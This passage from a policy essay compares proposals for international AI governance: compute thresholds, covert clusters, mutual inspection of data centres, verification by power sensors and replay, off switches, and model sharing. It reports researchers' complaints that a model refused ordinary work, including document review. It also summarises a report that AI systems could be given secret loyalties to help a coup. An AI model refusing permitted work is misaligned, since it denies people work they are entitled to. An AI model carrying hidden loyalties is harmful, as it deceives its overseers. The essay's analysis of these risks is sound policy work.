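At that rate they reach 10^22 FLOP in about 14 days and 10^24 in about four years. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest when the draft appeared, would take about 1,980 years. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, so they get about a week for 10^22 and two years for 10^24.

Critics object that the cluster limit is much too low. The largest training runs of 2025 did not cause a catastrophe, so critics see little reason to forbid a cluster that would need centuries to match those runs. If the standard were that an unregistered cluster should need 50 years to reach that level, even with training methods ten times as efficient, 64 H100s would be safe enough.

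The drafters reply that the critics are using the wrong target. The treaty forbids training above 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times lower than the critics' target, and 64 H100s could reach that limit in about a year. The reply is consistent, but it holds only if 10^24 FLOP is the right limit.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice of limit. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. The team compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff, where the right response is to brake. The team also expected the treaty to take one or two years to come into force, by which time developers would get more from the same compute. It accepts that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, and that a limit set too low would waste much of AI's value.

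By the same arithmetic, hidden clusters are a bigger problem. The times below again assume 16-bit numbers and 50% use, and the second column follows the drafters' judgement.

| H100s in the cluster | How easily inspectors could find it | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No need to register | 4 years | 1,980 years |
| 100 | Quite hard | 8 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 23 days | 32 years |
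| 10,000 | Probably easy | 2 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Easy | 6 hours | 4 months |

Someone with a thousand hidden H100s could break the ban in just over three weeks. That many chips would be less than 0.2% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China. Enforcing the ban would therefore take more than finding the giant data centres.

A cheater could also try to evade the limits by spreading a training run over many small clusters. The draft counts chips as one cluster if a fast connection links them or they work on the same task, and it limits the memory of an unregistered cluster. It would restrict research on how to train models across distant sites.

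### Does training compute still track capability?

A limit on training compute is useful only if models trained with less compute are also less capable. In December 2026, Anthropic reported that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that outsiders had usually overestimated the models' training compute and that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability.

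Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that training compute is a poorer indicator of which models are at the frontier than people had expected, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He wants regulators to lower their usual threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOPs. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than most competitors, so the lower threshold could bring more of its own models under regulation.

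backslashN (2026) wrote in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* that this is "really bad news" for treaties that rely on checking compute. Another user replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest ones may have used more compute, and that the most dangerous abilities may still need very large runs. The reply is reasonable, but the news still makes cheating look easier. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need three years for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP but less than eight months for one of 10^26.

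A limit on training compute also doesn't count the compute that models use while answering. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, get part of their strength from this compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of its four measures, driven by reasoning models.

Research still depends heavily on chips, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for it. The evidence therefore weakens the case for limiting single training runs more than it weakens the case for monitoring large clusters.

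One alternative is to limit a property of the model itself. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each developer would promise not to pass an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, and that it would probably be harder for a rival government to check than a count of chips.

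### What better methods do to a fixed limit

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and co-authors estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. A developer can then reach the same capability with a sixth of the compute it needed a year earlier. Other estimates range from 3 to 60 times a year, according to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*. Over three years these gains multiply:

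| Gain per year | Gain after three years | What a run of 10^24 FLOP would then be worth at today's efficiency | Time for 16 H100s to match today's run of 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | 73 years |
| 6 times | 216 times | 2.2 × 10^26 | 9 years |
| 60 times | 216,000 times | 2.2 × 10^29 | 3 days |

At the middle rate, a developer that stayed just under the ban's limit could build a model as good as one that takes 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP today. A run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no permission, could match a current run of 2.2 × 10^24, more than twice the treaty's present limit. To keep the ban equally strict, the council would have to lower the limit to about 5 × 10^21, below the level at which monitoring now begins. The tenfold improvement that the critics allow for over 50 years would take about 15 months.

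These figures probably overstate the effect on small runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and more in larger ones. In a hypothetical example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. A yearly rate measured on the largest models may therefore not apply at 10^22 or 10^24.

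The draft would also restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, or that improves AI chips. Work on specific uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. Each government would penalise violations in its own country. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters count about 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies and think only a few hundred are critical to frontier work. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but say that without these restrictions inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers.

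Even a perfect research ban couldn't undo progress made before it began. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, a delay of one to two years would let a run of 10^24 FLOP match one that used 6 to 36 times as much compute at the start of the delay. More than a year has passed since MIRI published the draft.

A ban aimed at human researchers may also come too late. In August 2025 the drafters judged that existing models could not do much to advance superintelligence, so their draft lets people keep running them. By December 2026, according to IT之家, McCandlish was saying that AI was starting to take on more research into algorithms, which could speed up progress even if training runs did not grow. Inspectors would then have to check what people were using models for, as well as whether anyone was training new ones. Scher and colleagues accept that this would be more invasive and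 might be impossible.

### Less competition, and two governments with the last word

Under the treaty, no company could pull ahead by training a much stronger model. But the companies with the best models when it took effect would keep them, and no newcomer could lawfully spend as much compute on a rival. The draft gives members no right to use a model they did not train unless its owner agrees. OpenAI or Anthropic might therefore own the world's best lawfully trained model for twenty years. Models with published weights would offer some competition, though the best of them are behind the leading closed models.

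The treaty would affect countries differently. China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, but it would get an equal vote with the United States and no longer have to fear an American superintelligence. Mid-sized countries would stop falling further behind, but they would also lose any chance of catching up, because a joint project of the kind Abecassis and colleagues recommend could not legally train a frontier model.

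The drafters worry most about the third kind of concentration, within governments. They concede that officials could abuse the power to centralise data centres, inspect training runs and track researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. This is a good argument if superintelligence is near and its owners could control it. Someone who doubts either point would have less reason to accept large new surveillance powers. The drafters suggest multilateral controls as one safeguard, but only two governments would have a vote.

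### How governments could lose the option

Governments may not want such a treaty now but may want one later. Barnett, who helped write the draft, considers in an August 2026 paper what could make it impossible by then. He describes four kinds of trouble:

- **Hardware.** Chips could spread to too many places for anyone to track, or countries could learn to deceive the monitors.
- **Training limits.** Better algorithms, or methods of training across many small sites, could let developers build dangerous models without a large cluster.
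- **Dangerous models.** Someone could train one before the rules exist.
- **Politics.** Voters and businesses could come to depend on AI progress, AI companies could gain more influence, or the United States and China could go to war.

A government that refuses inspections can later accept them, but published algorithms and copied weights are almost impossible to recall. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and its weights fit on an ordinary hard drive. Even if a developer deleted every copy, it could not prove this to a rival government. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. He also warns that they may recognise the point of no return only after they have passed it.

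He wants governments to track chips, stop chip-making equipment from spreading to countries unlikely to accept inspection, and limit direct chip sales to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large data centres. He also thinks a treaty would be harder to negotiate if more countries had advanced AI industries. Sharing paid access or rented compute would fit this advice, but sharing weights, algorithms or chips would conflict with it by making later restraint harder. Yet a country that fears dependence on the leaders would gain least from paid access or rented compute.

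### A treaty that relies on audits

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a less drastic rule, a conditional AI safety treaty that would let developers continue frontier research if they passed audits. Projects above a compute threshold would need close oversight. Auditors would examine the model, its security and the company's risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause a project if the danger was unacceptable.

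Because compute would be only a first filter, the treaty's drafters would not have to determine exactly how much compute makes a model dangerous, but they would have to set a threshold low enough to catch every dangerous model. The thresholds in the earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

Testing is the weak point. A small change in the wording of a question can alter a model's score, and nobody can foresee every way a model might cause harm. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Researchers also disagree about whether regulators should have to show that a model is dangerous before they stop it, or developers should have to show that it is safe. Because the tests are so uncertain, that choice could decide whether a project goes ahead.

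MIRI's team would add that an audit of a finished model comes too late if someone has already copied the weights. Security audits would reduce that risk, and auditors could pause a project during training. But they would need to notice the danger in time, which a ban on large training runs does not require.

The conditional treaty would let the leading companies pull further ahead as long as they passed its audits. Several countries' institutes would share the power to stop them, so that power would be spread more widely than under MIRI's council. The institutes that Scholefield and colleagues listed in early 2025 were in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Unless China joined, the network could pause American developers but not Chinese ones, which the US government would be unlikely to accept.

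## Inspecting each other's data centres: the AI 2040 plan

The United States would find limits on its own AI developers easier to accept if it could check that Chinese developers faced the same ones, and China would want the same assurance about American developers. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, proposed that each country inspect the other's data centres and have the power to shut them down. Its *AI 2040* presents this proposal, called "Plan A", as a year-by-year scenario in which the two governments reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

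The scenario's six authors recommend Plan A but don't expect governments to carry it out. In the story, American leaders make wise choices throughout, while China and every other country act as the authors think they really would. Under the plan, companies could keep training stronger models, which the MIRI draft would forbid, but only in monitored data centres and at a pace the American and Chinese governments had agreed on. They would also have to publish their research.

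### From the factory to a licensed site

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes how the deal would work:

1. Chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and manufacturers such as TSMC, supply AI chips only to licensed customers. Auditors from both countries check where new chips go.
2. The two governments find the chips already in use and establish where they all are.
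3. Owners move nearly all of these chips to licensed data centres, which the plan calls "whitesites". Each country's auditors may inspect the other's sites and the monitoring equipment in them.
4. The governments set a ceiling on how capable AI may become and raise it at the same time and the same rate in both countries. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba keep training and selling models below it.
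5. Each government gets the means to halt the other's AI chips.

Astral Codex Ten considers the first step easy because only a few companies design or make AI chips. But TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, so the step would put Chinese auditors in Taiwanese factories, which Taiwan's government might well oppose.

A second Astral Codex Ten post, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, compares the rules to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register with the government, accept inspections and prove that their stock is secure, but most other people hardly notice. The blogger guesses that the chip rules would raise prices by a few percent.

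Phones and laptops would stay outside the system. A single H100 costs about $40,000, and ordinary devices are very inefficient for training large models. AI 2040 estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do secretly. If production of consumer devices seemed likely to roughly double, governments might have to limit it or require chips that can't train AI.

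### Finding the chips that already exist

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, most are in data centres that are so large and use so much electricity that a country could hardly hide them. Investigators would trace the rest through customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and other suppliers.

Outside researchers can't yet get close to that figure, since Epoch AI's public data covers only about a quarter of world AI compute. Governments would do better because they have spy satellites and can demand records from electricity companies. But much of the census would still depend on sales records, which are often wrong for China.

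*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), an investigation for the research organisation C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace how restricted Nvidia chips still reach China. Some go to universities and some travel through Southeast Asia. The investigation also examines who owns a $4.6 billion chip importer already under American scrutiny. On 3 December 2026 US senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how many of its chips had ended up in China. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) treats the number as unsettled.

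Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about 4% of the world total that Stanford HAI gives, well above the 1.5% that the plan expects to miss. Smuggled chips are missing from the seller's records, but many probably run in ordinary Chinese data centres where inspectors could count them. A deal that forgave past smuggling would also give China a reason to declare them. Finding 98.5% is therefore still possible, but it would take cooperation or good intelligence as well as paperwork.

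The project's other estimates differ because they measure different things. The project estimates that as little as 0.1% of compute would be outside monitoring in an optimistic case. Its median estimate for a single secret project was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the other side would detect it, according to a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*. One branch of the scenario assumes a secret project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

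### Why the missing 1.5% sets a deadline

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. If 1.5% of them stayed hidden, the hidden chips would equal 3 million H100s, nearly three times the capacity of Colossus 2. Running at half their rated 16-bit speed, they could complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in four days, which is about the size of the largest runs of 2025. With 500,000 H100s, the same run would take a little over three weeks.

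A covert project could therefore build models like those of 2025 quite easily, and Plan A tolerates this. Its concern is the later point when the project's AI could improve itself fast enough to give its owner a decisive advantage over the other country. Plan A calculates that a government using the hidden 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach that point, and the deal has to achieve its purpose before then.

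The calculation assumes that the pace of research depends on compute. A hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have 1/400 of the world's compute, so it should advance far more slowly than the lawful companies. But it could copy any method they published. The plan is therefore to slow the discovery of better algorithms and have lawful developers advance mainly by adding chips, which a hidden project can't copy.

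That would mean reversing the recent pattern, in which better algorithms drove most of the capability growth at Anthropic. If governments failed to slow algorithmic progress, the covert project would benefit from it too, and the ten years could shrink considerably. But research needs a lot of compute, so a project with few chips would probably make few discoveries of its own.

A participant in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement would rather restrict the supply of chips and let work on algorithms continue. He thinks this could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases. Restricting chips would require fewer controls on researchers, but if the lawful stock grew more slowly, hidden chips would be a larger share of the total.

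Astral Codex Ten gives two more reasons to hurry. The first is that agreements between rivals don't last forever. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The second is that chips and algorithms keep improving, so a dangerous model might eventually need only the hardware of a university laboratory, and no census could find every machine of that size.

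The scenario's schedule follows from these limits. Companies train stronger models quickly in the early 2030s, then pause in the middle of the decade at about the level of the most brilliant humans. They use those models, under guard, to work out how to make more powerful AI safe. By around 2040, people trust the resulting systems enough to give them the final say over actions that could wreck the deal, such as launching nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to make policy. Without this handover, the plan has no obvious ending, because the covert project keeps advancing.

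### What inspectors could check

Once the chips are in licensed sites, each side has to know what the other is doing with them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere, examines whether that is possible. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train large models across many small data centres, that algorithms improve fast, and that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty may still have to cover.

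They concluded that countries couldn't verify rules on data centre computations today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Countries could already verify a joint project that pooled their resources, because members would see how the project used those resources. Rules on AI in weapons would remain hard to check even after five years.

Every method has weaknesses, so Harack and colleagues recommend combining several. Six approaches seem most useful:

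| Approach | What it observes | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence | Buildings, cooling, power supply and large purchases | What the chips are computing, and many smaller sites | In use |
| Inspectors on site and interviews with staff | Whether the declared chips and monitors are in place, and what employees know | Most of what happens inside the chips | Usable now, if governments allow access |
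| Electrical sensors | The current a chip draws, which differs between kinds of work | Which model is running and what people are using it for | Works in a small test |
| Taps on network cables, with replay | Data entering and leaving the chips, and whether an approved program gives the same result | Anything outside the sample that inspectors replay | In development |
| Slower connections and memory wipes | How much data can move between groups of chips or stay in them | These make training slower and don't identify it | Slower connections are feasible; wipes take too long |
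| Security features in chips, and cryptographic proofs | Which program ran, without necessarily revealing it | Anything the chip's designers failed to secure | Furthest from use |

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil around the supply cable to record the current drawn by a GPU (the usual type of AI chip) for 23.4 hours. He trained a detector only on permitted activity, when the chip was idle or running a finished model. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches in which the chip was training a model, including training he had tried to disguise in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, it found all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds.

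The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is good for a single chip, but at the same rate a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Even a false-alarm rate a thousand times lower would produce about eleven an hour. Inspectors could use such alarms to decide where to look, but a government could hardly treat one as proof of cheating. The detector also needs a complete and honest recording of permitted work to learn from, so inspectors would have to supervise that recording.

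Replay could provide stronger evidence. Inspectors record the data going into and out of a group of chips, choose some exchanges at random, and run the approved model again on separate computers to see whether the answers match. They need to check only a small share of the exchanges. If they replay one in a thousand, an operator has a 37% chance of escaping detection after falsifying a thousand exchanges and less than a 1% chance after falsifying five thousand. A large training run would involve far more false exchanges than that.

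For replay to work, a model must give exactly the same answer to the same input every time, which most AI software doesn't guarantee. This problem looks solvable. DeepSeek already uses software that gives repeatable results in its training runs and reports very little loss of speed, and the American company Thinking Machines reports a loss of about 5%.

Inspectors also need a definition of training that an operator can't dispute. One proposal is to define it by the amount of data and computation used. Answering a question takes an approved model, a few megabytes of text at most and a modest amount of computation, whereas a large training run needs around a million times as much data and computation. A rule could therefore limit what goes into each separate task, and nobody would have to judge the purpose of the code. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws a similar lesson from nuclear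 arms control, where definitions and procedures were tedious to negotiate but critical.

The other side's replay computers would handle secrets, which is awkward for companies and armies. Strict limits on outgoing data would protect the weights, since a model of a trillion bytes would take about 250 years to send at one kilobit per second. Such limits would protect training methods and private conversations much less well, because these can be short. Publishing research, as Plan A requires, would reduce the worry about methods but not about conversations.

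Cryptography might remove both. In principle, an operator can prove, without revealing the model, that a particular model produced an answer. In one small experiment, however, producing the proof took more than a million times as long as producing the answer. Inspectors could ask for proofs of only a few randomly chosen answers, though researchers disagree about whether this would reduce the computation enough.

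Regularly wiping the memory in a rack of chips would stop an operator from gradually building up a new model there. But in an initial test by the engineering company Amodo Design, a wipe that inspectors could verify took about 24 hours and still left some memory uncleared. At that speed, daily wipes would leave a data centre no time for other work.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the necessary equipment could be ready within one or two years, a more optimistic estimate than that of Harack and colleagues. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, points out that governments could sign an agreement before then. They could shut data centres down, use satellites and inspectors to confirm that the sites stayed shut, and reopen them as the monitoring equipment arrived. Better equipment would therefore make an agreement cheaper, which matters to companies that have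 spent hundreds of billions of dollars on these buildings. Panda urges experts to do the technical work now, even if the politics look hopeless, and proposes exchanges between verification specialists.

### An off switch for each side

Inspection can only show a government that the other side has broken the agreement. Plan A also needs a way to make cheating unattractive. This becomes more important as the deal goes on, because both countries would keep adding chips while the ceiling held their models back, and companies would discover powerful methods that they were forbidden to use. A government that left the deal could immediately use those methods on its extra chips.

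Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this accumulation to dry wood that a spark could ignite. If the deal collapsed, the race that followed would be much faster than if nobody had signed it, and more countries and companies could join. How bad that is depends on what would have happened otherwise. Risking a faster race adds little danger in the view of someone who thinks an unregulated race is 99% likely to kill everyone, but if the danger is put at 10%, and a chip shortage is expected to keep progress gradual, the plan could make things much worse.

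"AI 2040" proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could disable the other's AI chips, knowing that the other would retaliate in kind. A country that abandoned the deal to race ahead would therefore lose the chips it needed to do so. Eventually the chips would contain cryptographic controls that let either government halt them at any time. If that technology isn't ready, the countries would use cruder switches.

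*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) had already proposed a looser arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a country that tried to dominate the world through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Plan A would build that vulnerability into the hardware by agreement, using a switch that is more predictable than a cyberattack or a missile and less likely to kill anyone.

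Other parts of the plan are also meant to stop one country or company from getting too far ahead. Under the common ceiling, a company with twice as many chips as another could serve more customers but couldn't release a much stronger model. Countries that join would receive some of the compute and have data centres on their territory, a little like the bomb-material plants that the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed spreading around the world. AI 2040 predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader.

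The plan would also limit where AI can transform industry. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to China's within ten years. Equally capable AI models would therefore not be enough to preserve the balance between the two countries, so governments would confine this kind of growth to special zones that all members could monitor.

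These measures would reduce concentration among companies and spread compute among more countries, but only the US and China would control the off switches. A French company could own its chips and train its own model on French soil, and still have both shut down because of a dispute between the US and China. Astral Codex Ten describes the remaining members as observers without a real vote. A bridge power would replace its dependence on one supplier with dependence on two governments, either of which could stop its AI industry without consulting it.

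### Settling disputes

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a blogger's critique, complains that the plan explains in detail how each country could cripple the other but not how they would settle a disagreement first. The scenario includes one such disagreement. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators consider it safe. American regulators want to ban it, partly because safety tests done before release would mean little if the model could change afterwards. The American president telephones Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi finally agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

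The critic argues that countries usually sign agreements to avoid bargaining like this. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, agreed on procedures for disputes so that the stronger country would not simply get its way. He doubts the omission is an accident, because with only two main partners a vote can end in a tie, and neither would want to give the deciding vote to somebody else. He also sees no reason to expect bargaining by threats to produce wise decisions about safety, though in the scenario it generally does.

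One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone suggested one. He argued that even without one, two governments would be better off than they are now if they could see each other's research and had to handle each case as it came. The critic answered that even if this were true, it might not persuade a leader in Beijing or Washington to sign, because signing would definitely give power to a rival, while the danger from AI is uncertain.

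The critic makes the stronger case, although the gap may be easier to fill than he suggests. Two parties don't need a tiebreaker if they agree in advance on what happens when they disagree. The ceiling on capabilities seems to work this way already, since both countries must agree to raise it. They could likewise forbid each new method until both approved it. This would favour caution and let either country hold up research for selfish reasons, but neither would need to threaten the other's data centres to get a decision.

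### What governments could read

The critic's surveillance objection is to the taps on network cables, which he says would give governments physical access to nearly everything people ask AI systems and everything the systems answer, in readable form. In the scenario, most of the economy runs on AI, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors. Access to AI traffic would then reveal most of what companies, political campaigns and private citizens were doing.

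The plan offers some protection through "zero data retention", which means that the provider keeps no record of what users ask or what the model answers. The critic gives these worldwide caps:

| Treatment of users' data | Most compute allowed, in H100-equivalents | Share of the three caps combined |
|---|---|---|
| No records, for consumers | 100,000 | 0.0001% |
| No records, but only with some probability | 100 million | 0.1% |
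| No such protection | 100 billion | 99.9% |

The middle cap is about six times all the AI compute in the world, by Stanford HAI's count. But the scenario includes so many more chips that almost all AI use would still leave a record. The guaranteed protection covers less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity, and the critic expects that amount would run only fairly weak models. People also couldn't avoid monitoring by running the newest models on their own machines, because the plan would ban new advanced models with published weights.

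He adds that nothing would force governments to respect even these limits. The plan has elaborate threats to keep each country in the deal, but none to stop either from reading its citizens' conversations. Another participant asked why China would agree to Plan A with this protection when it could agree to the same plan without it.

The author who replied said the plan would still work reasonably well with far more unrecorded use and without the ban on published weights. He also argued that surveillance would be worse under almost every alternative, because fewer companies and countries would control frontier AI and the public would know less about what they did with it. He made an exception for "Plan S", a much longer halt to AI development. He said the danger that governments might later drop the privacy rules also exists under the other plans.

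Astral Codex Ten replies that people already live with a lot of monitoring. Before a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI had banned the attacker's account, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to warn the police. The blogger also argues that the January 2026 rules on chip exports already require many of the checks in Plan A. But those rules cover sales of certain chips to China, whereas the plan would cover every AI chip in the world. A company that reviews a few alarming conversations also has much less power than two governments with taps on almost all conversations.

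Much of this surveillance may be unnecessary for the deal. Inspectors don't need to know what users are asking to confirm that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model. Electrical sensors and slow connections reveal nothing about conversations, and some forms of replay would let inspectors compare coded records without reading the text. If these methods prove reliable, the caps on unrecorded use could be far higher. But governments would have to choose to raise them, and the plan gives citizens no way to require it.

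### Knowing when the other side has cheated

The threat to destroy compute works only if each country can tell when to carry it out. In nuclear deterrence the signal is clear, because radar stations in Canada, Greenland and Siberia can detect approaching missiles and bombers. The critic points out that AI has no such signal, and that the warning of a dangerous advance might come only when a panel of experts, known for disagreeing, reached a consensus. A leader would hesitate to wreck two economies on that basis, and the other side would know it.

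He expects governments to be tempted to use the switch for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China might gain from both sides losing their chips if its economy depended less on AI than America's. On present figures, the United States would lose about seven times as much compute as China. Chinese leaders might worry that an unstable American president would use the switch in a quarrel over something else. The switch has the advantage over a nuclear missile that it kills nobody, but this also makes it easier to use, which is a reason to fear it more.

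The argument for handling disputes case by case doesn't solve this problem, but the inspection system would solve part of it. If a country expelled the inspectors, cut the network taps or moved thousands of chips out of a licensed site, everyone would know within hours, and no panel of experts would have to interpret it. The two governments could list such acts in the agreement and reserve the switch for them.

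That would still leave cases in which a country keeps every monitor in place but does something its rival considers dangerous, such as the Chinese company's work on continual learning. It would also leave covert projects, which a government might suspect from intelligence reports it couldn't publish. An off switch in the licensed chips would not stop the hidden ones. Halting the licensed chips in response would punish the other country, but it would also give its covert project a much larger share of the remaining compute.

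## Requirements to share research and models

Mutual inspection would let the American and Chinese governments see what each other's AI companies were doing, but it would not give anyone else a better model. Several proposals would also make companies share their models or methods. The most limited would let selected outsiders use models that a company now keeps to itself. The most extensive, Plan A, would make companies publish almost all their research.

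### Models that companies keep to themselves

A developer's staff usually work with a new model for weeks or months before customers can use it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice require companies to plan for the risks of such internal use, but don't require them to let outsiders use the model.

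The delay matters more as companies use AI to build better AI. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that safety researchers and auditors outside a company should have models about as good as its employees have. It gives five reasons why they might not:

- The company never releases its best model, or offers it only to selected partners such as the military.
- It releases the model months after its own staff start using it.
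- The public version refuses more requests.
- Outsiders can't afford to use the model as heavily, or the company limits how much they can use it.
- Only employees can train the model further for a particular task.

The essay predicts that the first two will matter most and offers a guess that public models will lag three to six months behind internal ones. The table shows how much models of different ages might speed up software research, based on forecasts from the AI Futures Project.

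| Forecast date | Best internal model | Model three months older | Model six months older |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | about 2 times | about 1.5 times |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times |

With a six-month delay, employees would work about twice as fast as outsiders in June 2028 and almost 190 times as fast a year later. These forecasts are very speculative and, according to the essay, probably exaggerate the gap, because many outsiders do work that AI speeds up less. But if progress accelerates at all, the same delay will put outsiders further behind each year.

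The author doubted that refusals would be a serious obstacle. Several researchers disagreed in the discussion below the essay, because Anthropic's Fable model was already refusing to help with parts of their work. An employee of the research group Forethought said the model often blocked him when he was only reviewing documents. By contrast, OpenAI gave a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

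The essay leaves out competing companies, although they could do the most to reduce concentration. Another essay, *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, proposes giving them access too. Once a company began using a model internally, it would have to offer that model to researchers at rival companies.

Suppose Anthropic has the best model for coding and Google DeepMind has the best scientific data. Today Anthropic could use its coding model to build a better scientific model than DeepMind's. If Anthropic had to share the coding model, DeepMind could use it with its own data and would probably build the better scientific model. Each company would therefore gain less from automating AI research and have less reason to rush. Companies now guard this kind of advantage. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after OpenAI staff used Anthropic's coding tool shortly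 before the launch of GPT-5.

The proposal has some obvious problems, most of which the essay acknowledges. Companies that had fallen behind could compete again, which might speed up progress at first. Coding models also earn a lot of money, so companies would still want to build them. A company could charge its rivals unreasonably high prices or give them a weakened version of its model.

The essay says the rule would be easy to check, because a government would only have to confirm that rivals could use the same models as a company's own researchers. This would be easy only if the government knew which models those were, since a company could give its second-best model to everyone and keep the best for a small team. The essay concedes that the US government doesn't yet have the technical capacity to police internal use.

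*Position* (2025) proposes requiring any company that releases a frontier model to also publish a small "analog" model distilled from it, a duty that would be much easier to check. Researchers could study the small model and use what they learned to make the large one safer. But the duty would not cover models that a company has not released. A small copy would also be of little use to a competitor trying to reach the frontier.

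### Giving several bodies the same abilities

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines the concentration of power inside companies and governments. Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to obey. The report warns that a president or company director could replace these people with AI systems loyal to one person, or build secret loyalties into systems that others trust. A small group could also gain exclusive access to the best AI for hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

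To prevent this, Forethought recommends that companies share their most powerful systems with several independent bodies. Who should get access depends on what a system can do:

| Ability | Who should have access | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Military research | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them | Terrorists or hostile states could misuse it |
| Hacking | At first, only those protecting critical systems, with several parties watching | Defenders need time to fix weaknesses |
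| AI research | Company employees and auditors | Others must be able to detect hidden loyalties |
| Strategy | Usually the public; otherwise company staff and boards, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments | Most uses are beneficial, and the main danger is that one group has it alone |

Giving several trusted bodies access to a dangerous ability should limit both the risk of misuse, which is higher if everyone has access, and the risk of a coup, which is higher if only one person does. Forethought adds that a company can safely deny an ability to everyone only if nobody can get around its safeguards, because an insider who did so would be the only person with the ability.

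Companies would also have to tell these bodies what their models can do, who is using them and how much compute each use takes. The information would go to many of the company's employees, government officials, expert bodies and legislators from every major party. Auditors would need enough access to verify it.

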